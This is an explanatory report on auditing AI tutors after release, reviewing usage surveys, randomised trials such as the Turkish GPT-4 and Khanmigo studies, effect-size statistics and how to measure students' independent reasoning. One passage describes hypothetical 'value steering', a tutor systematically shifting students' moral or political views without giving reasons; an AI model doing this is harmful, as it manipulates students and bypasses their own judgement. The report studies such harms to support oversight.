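# Auditing AI tutors after release for effects on students' reasoning and values

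## What AI tutors are and what an audit after release would look for

An AI tutor helps a student learn by explaining, asking questions, or giving hints and feedback. It is built on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to write fluent replies. Some organisations build products specifically for tutoring, but more often the tutor is a general chatbot such as ChatGPT that a student uses at home for help with homework. These chatbots reached the public only in late 2022, so researchers have had little time to find out how they affect students' own abilities and opinions.

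An audit is a planned, repeated check of how a released tutor behaves and how it affects students, carried out by someone able to report an unwelcome result. Auditors would mainly check whether the tutor has made students worse at reasoning on their own or shifted their views without giving them reasons.

### Kinds of AI tutor

A general chatbot answers whatever a student asks. If the student pastes in an algebra problem, the chatbot will usually solve it, because it has no link to the course and no instruction to withhold the answer.

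A hint-giving chatbot can run on the same model as a plain chatbot. A teacher or developer writes instructions that precede the conversation, telling the model to guide the student and withhold the answer. That small change can matter a good deal. In a trial in Turkish high schools, students who had practised with a plain chatbot did worse on a later exam without AI, but those who had practised with a hint-giving version did not.

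Purpose-built tutors are built into a practice platform. The best-studied is Khanmigo, which the nonprofit Khan Academy launched in 2023. In the schools that Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied in *One Click Away*, the platform picked exercises to suit each student's latest test scores. Students could open Khanmigo in a chat window with one click, and it replied with hints and questions about the problem on the screen. Teachers could follow students' progress on a dashboard.

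In a few systems, a person supervises the AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study in five British secondary schools where a chat opened whenever a student's answer revealed a misconception. A model drafted each message, and an expert tutor vetted it before it was sent. This lets someone stop a bad reply, but it takes up adult time, which AI tutors are supposed to save.

These differences determine what an auditor can inspect. Khan Academy could supply Oreopoulos and Low with students' messages matched to their exercise records, but a school whose students use ChatGPT on their own phones has no such records.

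### How many students use them

The widest survey is PISA, the test and questionnaire that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives to 15-year-olds. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in the 2025 round. The OECD reports that 46% of students in OECD countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the results, reports that only 14% never or almost never use AI for any of the schoolwork tasks in the questionnaire, and that about one in five use it almost daily.

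American surveys ask different questions of different ages, so their figures don't form a single trend. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that in autumn 2025, 54% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, and 10% did all or most of their schoolwork that way. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey from the following spring, found that 70% of the same age group used AI tools of some kind for schoolwork. *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*, from the California School Boards Association (CSBA), reports on a survey that did repeat its question. It found that the share of students from middle school through college who used AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December.

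Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) polled 1,054 British undergraduates in December 2025 for *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* and found that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work and 61% had asked it to explain concepts.

Most of this use involves general chatbots. Common Sense Media found that 68% of American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork use multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and 14% use tutors such as Khanmigo. This means that roughly one in ten of all American teenagers uses a purpose-built tutor. An audit programme that covered only the products schools buy would miss most of what students use.

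In the same survey, a quarter of users said they sometimes hand in an AI answer unchanged. But 77% also use AI without getting a direct answer, for instance to check finished work, and many students clearly do both. Two thirds say AI helps them understand their schoolwork, while 38% say they come up with fewer ideas of their own because of it. These are impressions, and students are badly placed to judge because they can't see what they would have learned without the chatbot.

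### The two harms

A tutor weakens independent reasoning when its users can do less alone than they could have done if they had never used it. Nearly all students improve over a school year, so this harm may not appear as a decline. If a student gains six marks with the tutor but would have gained ten without it, the tutor has reduced the gain by four marks, yet the student's report still shows progress. Assisted performance, meaning how well a student does while the tutor is available, may rise throughout. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, a research review by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, finds that students often do better with AI at hand, but that the improvement does not always carry over to work without it. Only an unaided test, which students take without any AI, can show whether it does.

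Some loss of skill is acceptable. Many adults who grew up with calculators are slow at long division, and few people consider this a failure of their schooling. Schools accepted that loss openly. A calculator is nearly always within reach, and pupils still learn what division is for, when to use it and how to tell whether an answer is plausible. An AI tutor that chooses the method and checks the result makes those judgements for the pupil too.

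An auditor would need to agree with the school beforehand on a list of what students should still be able to do alone. People will disagree about the list. Someone may argue that students no longer need to write first drafts themselves, just as they no longer need to do long division by hand. Part of that dispute is factual, because students who stop drafting might also get worse at judging other people's arguments, which would mean that drafting supported more than essay writing.

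The harm to values is value steering, a systematic shift in students' moral, political or social views that comes from the tutor rather than from reasons they have weighed. For example, a tutor that helps with essays on immigration might always set out one side first and in more detail, even if every sentence it writes is accurate. If its users lean toward that side a year later and comparable students don't, the tutor has steered them. That differs from learning, where a student meets a strong argument, weighs it against the alternatives and changes sides.

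A civics course that teaches tolerance is a harder comparison, because it also sets out to change views, partly by example and repetition. It is legitimate mostly because its aim is public. Parents can read the syllabus and object to it, a school answers for it, and students can argue with the teacher. An AI tutor, however, may have a slant that nobody chose or has looked for. A shift in students' views therefore counts against a tutor when it lies outside what the course openly sets out to teach and the students did not reason their way to it. The second condition is hard to test, since people readily supply reasons afterwards for views they reached some other way. There is also less research to draw on. Barnard and colleagues note that the causal studies are concentrated in mathematics and computer science, with much less on social studies.

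### How a trial measures an effect

Comparing users with non-users will not establish whether a tutor does harm. In PISA 2025, students who did not use AI to summarise texts, research topics or draft assignments outscored those who did by around 20 points in science. Schleicher (2026), in *PISA 2025*, equates that with about a year of schooling, but warns that AI may not have caused the gap, since struggling students may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. In Thailand and Macao, students who drafted with AI every week or every day scored more than 20 points higher than their classmates. Frequent users also tend to come from better-off homes, which further complicates the comparison.

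A randomised trial avoids this problem by deciding at random who receives the tutor. The students who don't receive it form the control group, and their results provide an estimate of how the tutor's users would have done without it. Any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance, and statisticians can calculate how large those differences are likely to be.

In an invented example, a school randomly assigns 50 students to two classes of 25. For a term, one class practises mathematics with an AI tutor and the other, the control class, practises without one. The tutor class solves 80% of its practice problems and the control class solves 65%. Both classes then take the same test without assistance. The tutor class averages 66 out of 100 and the control class averages 70.

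Whether four marks is a lot depends on how widely students' scores usually vary. The standard deviation (SD) measures this. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, or loosely the distance of a typical student from the average. Suppose it is 20 marks in both classes. The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the SD:

effect size = (66 − 70) / 20 = −0.2

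Dividing by the SD lets researchers compare tests with different scales. Oreopoulos and Low put the average benefit of human tutoring at roughly 0.3 SD, and that of older mathematics software at 0.05 to 0.20 SD. A loss of 0.2 SD would cancel about two thirds of the average benefit of human tutoring.

But 50 students are few, and another draw of the lots would have produced a different gap. The standard error estimates how much the gap would vary from draw to draw. With 25 students in each class it is

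standard error = 20 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 5.7 marks

As a rule of thumb, the true effect probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate, here between a loss of 15 marks and a gain of 7. The school has learned almost nothing. With 2,500 students in each group the standard error would shrink to about 0.6, the range would run from a loss of 5.1 marks to a loss of 2.9, and the school would have good grounds for worry. (The formula treats students as independent of each other. Classmates share a teacher, so a trial that assigns whole classes needs more students than it suggests.)

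The Khanmigo study is one such trial, and Oreopoulos and Low believe it is the largest and longest of an AI tutor in public schools. Over two school years, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, they randomly assigned one or two of the three grades in each school to practise on Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades carried on as before. Being assigned to the programme raised scores on the district's benchmark test by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

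That is a small gain, with no sign of an average loss. It is weaker evidence about the tutor itself, because the trial changed the practice platform and the tutor together, and the gain is roughly as large as the one Khan Academy practice seems to produce without AI. Mathematics scores also don't measure students' views.

### Why a test before release is not enough

Schleicher observes that few countries would let millions of children receive a new vaccine before rigorous clinical trials, yet schools routinely adopt new technology with far less scrutiny. This comparison supports testing AI tutors before release. Regulators also keep monitoring vaccines after approval because some harms are too rare or too slow to show up in a trial, and AI tutors need this later monitoring even more than vaccines do.

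Students don't use a tutor the way its designers tested it. The Tennessee students had Khanmigo in a timetabled session with a teacher present, and even so the median student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised. At home there is no teacher, and students can easily open a chatbot that will simply give them the answer. School rules do little to prevent this. Common Sense Media found that 44% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork had found an AI tool blocked at school, and 59% of those used a personal device to reach it instead.

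The product also changes. Khan Academy altered Khanmigo in the middle of the trial so that it opened by default, and was replacing the version under study by the time the results appeared in August 2026. Khan Academy's *Built in the Open* describes a tutor rebuilt "from the ground up" and due to reach all districts that summer. Running a new trial for every version would not solve the problem, because a two-year trial would outlast the version it tested and a two-week trial would miss slow effects.

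Slow effects are the ones that short studies handle worst. Barnard and colleagues cite a review that found more than 800 papers on AI in schools and only 20 strong causal studies, most of the student-facing ones concerned with brief use. (None of those tested a student-facing tool in American schools, a gap that the Khanmigo trial has since begun to fill.)

Suppose using a tutor sets students back by 0.01 SD a month. After one month, a trial would need about 80,000 students in each group for that loss to be two standard errors from zero. If the loss builds steadily over a nine-month school year, it reaches 0.09 SD, more than the gain in Tennessee, and about 1,000 students in each group would be enough to detect it. Pre-release testing can catch a tutor that gives wrong answers or hands over solutions on request, but it ends too soon to measure a loss that builds over a school year.

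### The parts of an audit

Standing audits of AI tutors are still only a proposal, and very little of what they would need exists. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom*, a short commentary, describes American school districts as choosing AI tools with "almost no infrastructure to evaluate whether any of it is working". An audit would need to measure outcomes with unaided tests of reasoning and questions about students' views, preferably from people with no stake in the tutor. It would also need to correct for the known ways in which education studies overstate benefits and leave disappointing results unpublished. The auditor would need records of use to check whether students did what the designers intended, and could put the same questions to each new version of the tutor to detect a change in its behaviour before any student's scores moved. The audit would need a fair comparison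 every year, for example with a holdout group, meaning students or classes chosen at random to go without the tutor or to keep an earlier version. It would also need a harm threshold fixed in advance, meaning the size of loss that would require action. Someone would need the power to obtain the data, publish the result and have the tutor changed or withdrawn.

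## What trials show about students' work once the tutor is removed

Since 2023 researchers have run dozens of trials of AI tutors, and many ended by giving all students the same test without the tutor. In some trials, students who had used a tutor learned less than those who hadn't, and in others they learned more. Much of the difference between these results seems to come from what students did with the tutor and what they would have done without it, although the trials that compare ways of using a tutor don't all agree.

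### The Turkish high school trial

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes the trial that began the argument. *PNAS* published the paper in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The trial took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Its four 90-minute mathematics sessions covered about 15% of the term's curriculum in each of three grades. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on exercises, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

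The researchers varied only how students practiced. Some classes worked with their textbooks and notes, while others had laptops with a chat window running GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. In the plain version, the model's instructions contained the problem and a request to help the student solve it. In the hint-giving version, they also contained the correct solution, a teacher-written list of common mistakes, and an instruction never to reveal the full solution.

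During practice, the control classes averaged 28.4 out of 100. The plain chatbot raised that average by 13.7 marks (48%), and the hint-giving version raised it by 36.1 marks (127%). On the exam, the control classes averaged 32.1. Students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 5.4 marks lower (about 0.19 SD), which is the 17% loss that news reports and later papers usually quote. Those who had practised with the hint-giving version scored 0.4 marks lower, which is not a detectable difference.

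Two standard errors either side of the plain chatbot's effect give a range from a loss of about 10 marks to a loss of 1, so some loss is likely but its size is uncertain. For the hint-giving version, the range is a loss of 3 marks to a gain of 2, so "about level" here does not rule out a small harm. The range includes a loss of 0.1 SD, which is larger than the gain Oreopoulos and Low found for Khanmigo in Tennessee.

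Accounts of this trial give different sample sizes, all correct, because they count different things. Bastani and colleagues report "nearly a thousand" students, of whom 943 completed the opening survey. The researchers excluded honours classes from the main analysis because the school doesn't fill them at random, which left 839 students. The main results use 2,848 observations because each student counts once per session, a little over three times on average.

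Students misjudged how the tutors had affected their learning. Those who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the hint-giving version wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. A school that relied on student feedback would therefore have missed the problem.

The exam came minutes after the practice and covered the same kinds of problem. The results show only that students got less out of that hour of practice than they would have with a textbook, not that their ability to reason declined.

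### Trials that found gains

An experiment in Berlin had the opposite result with the same family of model. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics textbook excerpt before a test in which they earned money for each correct answer. One group had only the text, a second also had a GPT-4 tutor that drew on the course material, and a third got the tutor after reading alone for ten minutes. Students with either kind of access to the tutor scored 0.23 SD higher on the unaided test than those with only the text.

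Fischer and colleagues had predicted that the ten-minute delay would help, because students would have to read before they asked. Students with unrestricted access gained 0.34 SD, while those who had to wait gained 0.13 SD, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two groups is also uncertain (p = 0.066, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time). The trial therefore doesn't support the prediction that waiting is better, though it doesn't prove that waiting is worse.

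The Berlin students had to understand a text and had no exercises to hand over, so the tutor could do little for them except explain. They also couldn't take notes, leave early or open another website. The Turkish students, by contrast, had graded exercises that their chatbot would do for them.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) used a task that a chatbot could do. It gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about gene editing, carbon capture or blockchain and write an essay of about 500 words. Roughly half could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and about two thirds of those did. On an unaided quiz right after the task, the students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher than the others. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 SD) ahead, and the essays they wrote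 without help scored 0.24 SD higher.

The gains measured a week later fall just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Walker and colleagues at Stanford, whose review of the field appears below, record no improvement in the overall quality of the unaided essays. More students in the AI group broke the rules of the first quiz, and the immediate gain shrank to 0.15 SD when Contractor and Reyes dropped everyone who admitted doing so. Nobody broke the rules a week later. Students with AI also spent less of their time writing and more of it reading, which should help on a quiz about facts. The tests could hardly detect the effect of one missed chance to practise writing, but a year of missed practice might show in students' essays.

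Two school trials also found gains, both with a teacher running the sessions. Contractor and Reyes summarise a World Bank trial in Edo State, Nigeria, in which De Simone and colleagues (2025) studied 759 secondary students. Those in the programme practised English after school with Microsoft Copilot, guided by a teacher. They scored 0.24 SD higher in English on an unaided test and 0.21 SD higher on the school's ordinary end-of-term exam. The exam result is more persuasive because the researchers didn't design the exam around the programme. But the gain may be due as much to the teacher and the extra hours as to the chatbot.

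Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI (2026) randomised 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in every second lesson. They set the objectives, put students in pairs and led class discussions. Their students gained 0.26 SD on an unaided test, and those who started out stronger gained more. Google makes the tutor, so an independent group should try to replicate the result.

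Other trials found little or no effect on learning. Bassner and colleagues (2026) gave programming students in Munich either ChatGPT or a tutor designed for the course. Both groups did better on the exercise than students without AI, but neither learned more. Franco and colleagues (2026) taught Esperanto to 572 students in Nottingham and found no difference on the exam, whether or not students were given written advice on using ChatGPT to learn.

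| Trial | Students | AI tool | Unaided result compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | 839, Turkish high school | GPT-4, plain | −0.19 SD |
| | | GPT-4, hint-giving | −0.01 SD |
| De Simone and colleagues | 759, Nigerian secondary schools | Microsoft Copilot with a teacher | +0.24 SD (English), +0.21 SD (school exam) |
| LearnLM Team and Fab AI | 1,423, grades 7–8 in Sierra Leone | Gemini Guided Learning with a teacher | +0.26 SD |
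| Fischer and colleagues | 334, university | GPT-4 tutor | +0.34 SD (unrestricted), +0.13 SD (delayed) |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211, university | GPT-4o | +0.28 SD (at once), +0.21 SD (a week later) |
| Franco and colleagues | 572, university | ChatGPT | +0.04 SD (plain), −0.12 SD (with advice) |
| Bassner and colleagues | 275, university | ChatGPT or course tutor | −0.01 SD, −0.07 SD |

Most of these figures come from a table in which Contractor and Reyes collected the unaided results of 14 earlier trials. On average, the trials found a gain, and only the plain chatbot in Turkey produced a clear loss. These results are less reassuring than they seem because nine of the 14 trials took place in universities and four had fewer than 100 participants. They also don't include Barcaui's (2025) trial of 85 Brazilian undergraduates, in which those who had prepared a presentation with ChatGPT did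 worse on a surprise test 45 days later.

### What the comparison group was doing

Some favourable results do not measure what an auditor would want to know. In a Harvard physics course, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with active learning classes, in which students work through problems together. The tutor did better, and the comparison was demanding because active learning is good teaching. But Contractor and Reyes point out that students chose how long to spend with the tutor, so the result mixes the tutor's effect with the effect of time spent studying.

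Chung and colleagues (2026) gave all 770 students in a five-month Python course in Taiwan the same GPT-4o tutor. For half of them, software chose each practice problem based on how they had been working. For the rest, the problems ran from easy to hard. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who reviewed the research for Stanford's AI Hub for Education in November 2026, report that the adaptive order raised scores on an unaided certification test by 0.15 SD. This is good evidence for adapting problems to each student, but the trial can't show whether the tutor itself helped or harmed them because it had no comparison group without the tutor.

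A control group can also be too easy to beat. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a study run by the company Handshake AI, tested 13 AI tutors on 2,383 students preparing for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. After an hour of tutoring, students took an unaided test with new questions. Those with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than a control group that had spent the hour watching videos on unrelated subjects, but almost any revision might have done as well. A more useful comparison is with human tutors, whose students improved by about the same amount as the AI tutors' students, with a difference of 0.6 points.

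The trial in five British schools in which people vetted every AI message also had no group working without support. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) compared the vetted AI with human tutors and written hints. Students answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after help from the vetted AI, 60.7% after help from a human tutor and 56.2% after a written hint. The AI's lead over human tutors could be due to chance.

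### Persistence

Students may also do worse alone because they give up sooner. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Participants worked through a series of problems, and some of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the solution. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

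In the first experiment, on fractions, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants with AI could reach three by copying. The main exclusions removed far more people from the control group, which left it with stronger participants.

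Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a larger experiment. They screened people with a short test before any AI appeared, and they gave the control group a sidebar and then took it away. The gap in solved problems shrank to 0.20 SD, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%. The AI group skipped 10% of problems and the control group 7%, a difference no longer distinguishable from chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, analysed only 168 people and found larger gaps again. The AI group solved 76% of problems against the control group's 89%, and skipped 8% against 1%.

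The evidence that people perform worse immediately after losing the AI is fairly good, but the evidence that they give up more readily is weaker. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so skipping measured their willingness to try when nothing depended on it. A student in a graded exam has more reason to try. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day. Their results would look much the same whether people were briefly irritated at losing a convenient tool or starting to form a lasting habit.

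### Does the tutor replace the effort that produces learning?

Most later researchers share Bastani and colleagues' explanation for the loss in Turkey. To solve a problem, whether in an exercise or an exam, a student has to recall a method, decide whether it fits, carry it out and notice when something has gone wrong. If a chatbot does these steps in the exercise, the student finishes it without having practised them for the exam.

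GPT-4's mistakes do not clearly explain why students did worse on the exam. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", the most common message from students with the plain version, it was right only 51% of the time. If these mistakes had misled students, their scores should have fallen most on exam problems that matched the ones GPT-4 had reasoned through wrongly, but Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign of that. They also found that GPT-4's arithmetic slips hurt practice scores about as much as its errors of logic, although high school students should be able to catch such slips if they read the working. Many students seem to have copied the answer without reading the working.

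The two versions of the tutor differed in more than one way. The hint-giving version withheld answers, but it also had correct solutions and teachers' notes, so the trial can't separate the effects of these changes.

If AI use hurts later performance by replacing students' effort, people who ask for answers should do worse than people who ask for hints. This was the case in the larger fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues. The 61% of the AI group who said they had used it mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Those who hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group, which had no access to it. Going without a chatbot for ten minutes is unlikely to improve anyone's skill at fractions, so the people who didn't use it were probably already good at them. Differences in existing skill may also explain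 some of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

Contractor and Reyes similarly found that students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in much better essays but had lost the advantage a week later. The evidence is similarly limited, because these students made up 9% of those who used the AI, or about six people.

Experiments that randomly assign how people use a tool prevent them from sorting themselves into groups. One such experiment followed more than 200 chess students for three months, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Some students received automatic tips at chosen moments, while others received the same tips and could also ask for the best move at any time. The first group improved by 64% and the second by 30%, and the gap was still there weeks later. Students in the second group asked sparingly at first, but by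 the end they were asking every three or four moves, and some told the researchers they knew it was bad for them. The results strongly support the idea that help on demand can displace practice. They don't show that either group did worse than it would have without AI, because the magazine describes no group that worked without it.

Contractor and Reyes list six experiments in which researchers steered some users of a tool towards learning with it. Steering raised later scores in four, including the Turkish trial. In another of the four, Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) had some English 14- and 15-year-olds take notes while using a chatbot, and these students scored 0.13 to 0.14 SD higher than those who only chatted. In Nottingham, written advice from Franco and colleagues persuaded students to paste in fewer questions, but their exam scores didn't rise, which suggests that pasting wasn't what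 held them back.

Cao and colleagues (2026) reported the result that is hardest to reconcile with the theory. Walker and colleagues describe how 199 American college students practised with feedback from GPT-5. One group immediately got the correct answer and an explanation. The other got encouragement, then prompts and hints, and finally the answer. The second group reported more mental effort and submitted more attempts, but scored lower on the test.

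So making students work harder is not enough. The timing of the answer may explain why Cao's results differ from Bastani's. In Cao's experiment, GPT-5 gave feedback on a task, so its answer came as a correction, whereas Bastani's Turkish students could ask for an answer before attempting the problem. A clear explanation just after a mistake may teach more than a string of hints, especially if the hints are vague. Walker and colleagues suggest that the quality of the guidance matters too, since teachers wrote the notes behind the Turkish hints, while a model generated the hints in Cao's experiment. No single trial has yet varied timing and quality separately, so both explanations remain guesses.

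*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) also found that extra effort led to little extra learning. The trial included more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County, the Tennessee district that also hosted the Khanmigo trial. Half of the students had an AI tutor beside their exercises that guided them through mistakes without giving direct answers. These students worked more slowly and recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts, but a test a week later showed that they had learned no more overall than the other students. They gained about three percentage points on one practised exercise, but only if they had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, and that gain was on the edge of statistical significance. The rule still deserves attention because a student who copies one answer must still solve the next problem.

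A tutor's refusal to give answers is therefore poor evidence to an auditor that it is safe, and giving answers does not necessarily make a tutor harmful. The best explanation for the loss in Turkey is still that students used the tutor in place of their own effort, since they could skip exactly the work that the exam tested.

How students use AI may matter even more outside a laboratory, where they can also use it to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes, like Fischer and colleagues, fixed the study time, so students spent any minutes the tutor saved on more studying. Barcaui's Brazilian students could stop when they liked. Those with ChatGPT prepared for 3.2 hours, against 5.8 hours for the others, and this difference may explain much of their lower scores. In a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), the exam losses were mainly among those who finished their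 homework fastest. AI users who took as long as their classmates without AI scored the same as them. Records from the mathematics platform ALEKS also show students spending less time on problems they could paste into a chatbot. Contractor and Reyes warn against concluding from the gains in their study that widespread use of AI will raise learning.

### Long-term effects

Walker and colleagues found 52 papers with strong causal evidence on AI in education, 42 of them on tools for students. They conclude that AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, although neither use has consistent effects. Of the 28 student studies added since March 2026, five took place in American schools and most of the rest involved universities.

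The trials provide very little evidence about lasting effects. A few found gains that survived from three days to a week, and Walker and colleagues judge that the evidence does not yet show whether any last longer. There is similarly little evidence about whether harm lasts. Barcaui's test after 45 days and the chess study's follow-up are among the few that measured effects after more than a week or two, and neither involved a tutor in an ordinary school. The main exception is the two-year Khanmigo trial, which found no average loss, but its students used the tutor sparingly and the tutor would not do their work for them.

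No trial has yet followed schoolchildren for a year or more as they used the kind of general chatbot that most of them use at home. The loss in Turkey would be serious if it built up with every homework assignment, but would hardly matter if students recovered by the next lesson.

### Results from older models

The models in these trials span about three years. The Turkish students used GPT-4 in 2023, and Fischer's Berlin students still had a GPT-4 tutor in February 2025. The trials by Contractor and Reyes and by Chung and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Liu and Cao used GPT-5. Only Northcutt and colleagues tested a wide range of models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

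Chatbots' accuracy has changed the most since 2023. GPT-4 got about half of the Turkish exercises wrong. Two years later, tutors reviewed their corrections to 3,617 messages from LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, and found five factual errors, though the model had been given explanations of each question. A chatbot that is nearly always right will raise practice scores further, widening the gap between the work students hand in and what they can do on their own.

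The effect of an accurate plain chatbot on the unaided exam is harder to predict. Bastani and colleagues also analysed the Turkish trial's results problem by problem, allowing for how often GPT-4 got each one wrong. For a problem that GPT-4 always got right, their estimates imply that the plain chatbot would raise practice scores by 36 marks out of 100, about as much as the hint-giving version did. The implied loss on the exam is 3.5 marks, with a standard error of 2.7, so the true effect could be zero. The trial alone therefore can't establish that an accurate plain chatbot does harm. Liu's experiments provide some evidence that it can, because people did worse afterwards even though GPT-5 had been given the right answers. However, the participants were adults, and the sessions lasted about 15 minutes.

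Copying depends more on the student's habits than on the model, and students have even less reason to check a better model's answers, so that part of the Turkish result probably applies to better models too. The results for explanation may also apply. In the GRE study, students tutored by Gemma 4 31B, a small model that anyone can download, improved about as much as those with human tutors, at a cost of about seven cents a session. A stronger model may add little if a cheap one already explains well enough for an hour of revision.

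An auditor can expect students to copy from a new model much as they copied from GPT-4, but would have to measure again how much the copying harms their work once the tutor is removed.

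## Which measures capture independent reasoning

Most trials of AI tutors have tested students on material they practised minutes or days earlier, but an auditor has to find out whether months with a tutor have left students less able to reason alone. Possible measures range from course grades to brain recordings, and some would improve even as students' own reasoning got worse.

### From a score to a claim

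In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argued that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. Marks on an algebra exam may be good evidence that students have learned algebra but poor evidence that they can spot a weak argument in a newspaper. Messick applied this to any systematic record of behaviour, so a count of chatbot messages or a brain recording has to meet the same standard as an exam.

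According to Messick, a score can fail in two ways to reflect what the test is meant to measure. First, the test may be too narrow. An exam that repeats the practice problems with new numbers shows whether students can carry out a method but not whether they can choose one. Second, something irrelevant may affect the scores. A weak reader may fail a word problem despite knowing the mathematics, and a student who has seen a reading test's passage before may do well without understanding it. With AI tutors, the obvious danger is that students use a chatbot during a test they are supposed to take alone.

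Michael Kane, another specialist in testing, divided the path from an answer sheet to a decision into four steps, explained in *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*. Suppose an auditor wants to claim that a student reasons less well alone because of the tutor. First, markers must score the answers fairly, preferably without knowing who had the tutor. Second, the auditor generalises from the problems on the test to others like them, which is risky if the test had only three. Third, the auditor extrapolates from the test to life outside it, where students aren't told which method a problem needs. Finally, the auditor draws implications, for instance that the loss is large enough for the school to withdraw the tutor.

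A low score has many possible causes, so attributing it to the tutor requires separate evidence. An auditor can use a comparison group to show that students like these reason less well on their own, on average, than they would have without the tutor, but not to show this about any one child.

A measure also has to be reliable, which means that a student who took the test again would get much the same score. Reliability runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between students, with luck accounting for the rest. Luck widens the spread of scores, and this shrinks the effect size:

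observed effect size = true effect size × √reliability

If the true loss is 0.2 SD, a trial with a perfectly reliable test needs about 200 students in each group for the loss to be two standard errors from zero. If the test's reliability is 0.5, the measured loss shrinks to about 0.14 SD and the trial needs about 400 students in each group. So an audit of large groups can use a test that is too short to assess individual students, but adding students doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

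### The stock–formation gap

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, offers a notation that helps to keep the candidate measures apart. People are in the stock state (S) if their ability in some field is largely formed and they use AI to apply it. They are in the formation state (F) if that ability is still developing. An experienced programmer who starts to learn an unfamiliar library is in formation for that library. Five more quantities describe what happens when someone uses AI:

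- Z is the assigned condition, meaning how the tool is set up, for example to give answers, hints or feedback.
- A is the realised allocation, meaning which parts of the thinking the person actually does, such as planning, writing, checking and correcting.
- Y is the immediate output, such as a finished essay.
- K0 is what the person can do without AI at the start.
- K1 is what the person can do without AI after a period of use, including what they still remember later and can apply to new problems.

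The change in unaided ability is then

ΔK = K1 − K0

Companies that run chatbots can observe Y, and roughly estimate A, across millions of conversations, mostly with skilled workers. Experiments measure ΔK, mostly among students, but with at most about a thousand participants. Fan calls this mismatch the stock–formation gap, and knows of no system that measures how sustained use affects ΔK among learners at large. Fan claims only that the existing data can't settle whether AI is eroding people's skills.

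An audit needs one more subtraction, since a positive ΔK can hide a loss. If students gain six marks with a tutor and comparable students gain ten without it, the tutor's effect is

average ΔK with the tutor − average ΔK without it = 6 − 10 = −4

Distinguishing Z from A is also useful because a tutor's settings don't determine how students use it. One student may click through hints until there is nothing left to work out, while another may get a full solution and check every line.

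Fan's notation leaves open which test should stand for K, and most of the difficulty lies there.

### Measures taken while students have the tutor

Assisted performance is a measure of Y. It is easy to collect and can be very reliable, but it reflects the student and the tutor together. A better model could raise it without any student learning anything. In *Looking Beyond the Hype*, Bauer, Greiff and colleagues (2025) accept that better work during an AI-supported task may suggest some learning, but they consider it sufficient evidence only if the improvement lasts once the AI is gone.

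Researchers have counted students' performance with AI help as learning. In 2025, Deng and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies, and reported that ChatGPT raised academic performance by 0.70 standard deviations. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) re-examined its 63 comparisons. Fourteen had no direct measure of learning and often relied on students' own ratings. In another seven, the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test. In one of these, students translated a text with ChatGPT while the control group translated it by hand. Lawson and colleagues accepted only 41 comparisons as having true direct measures of learning.

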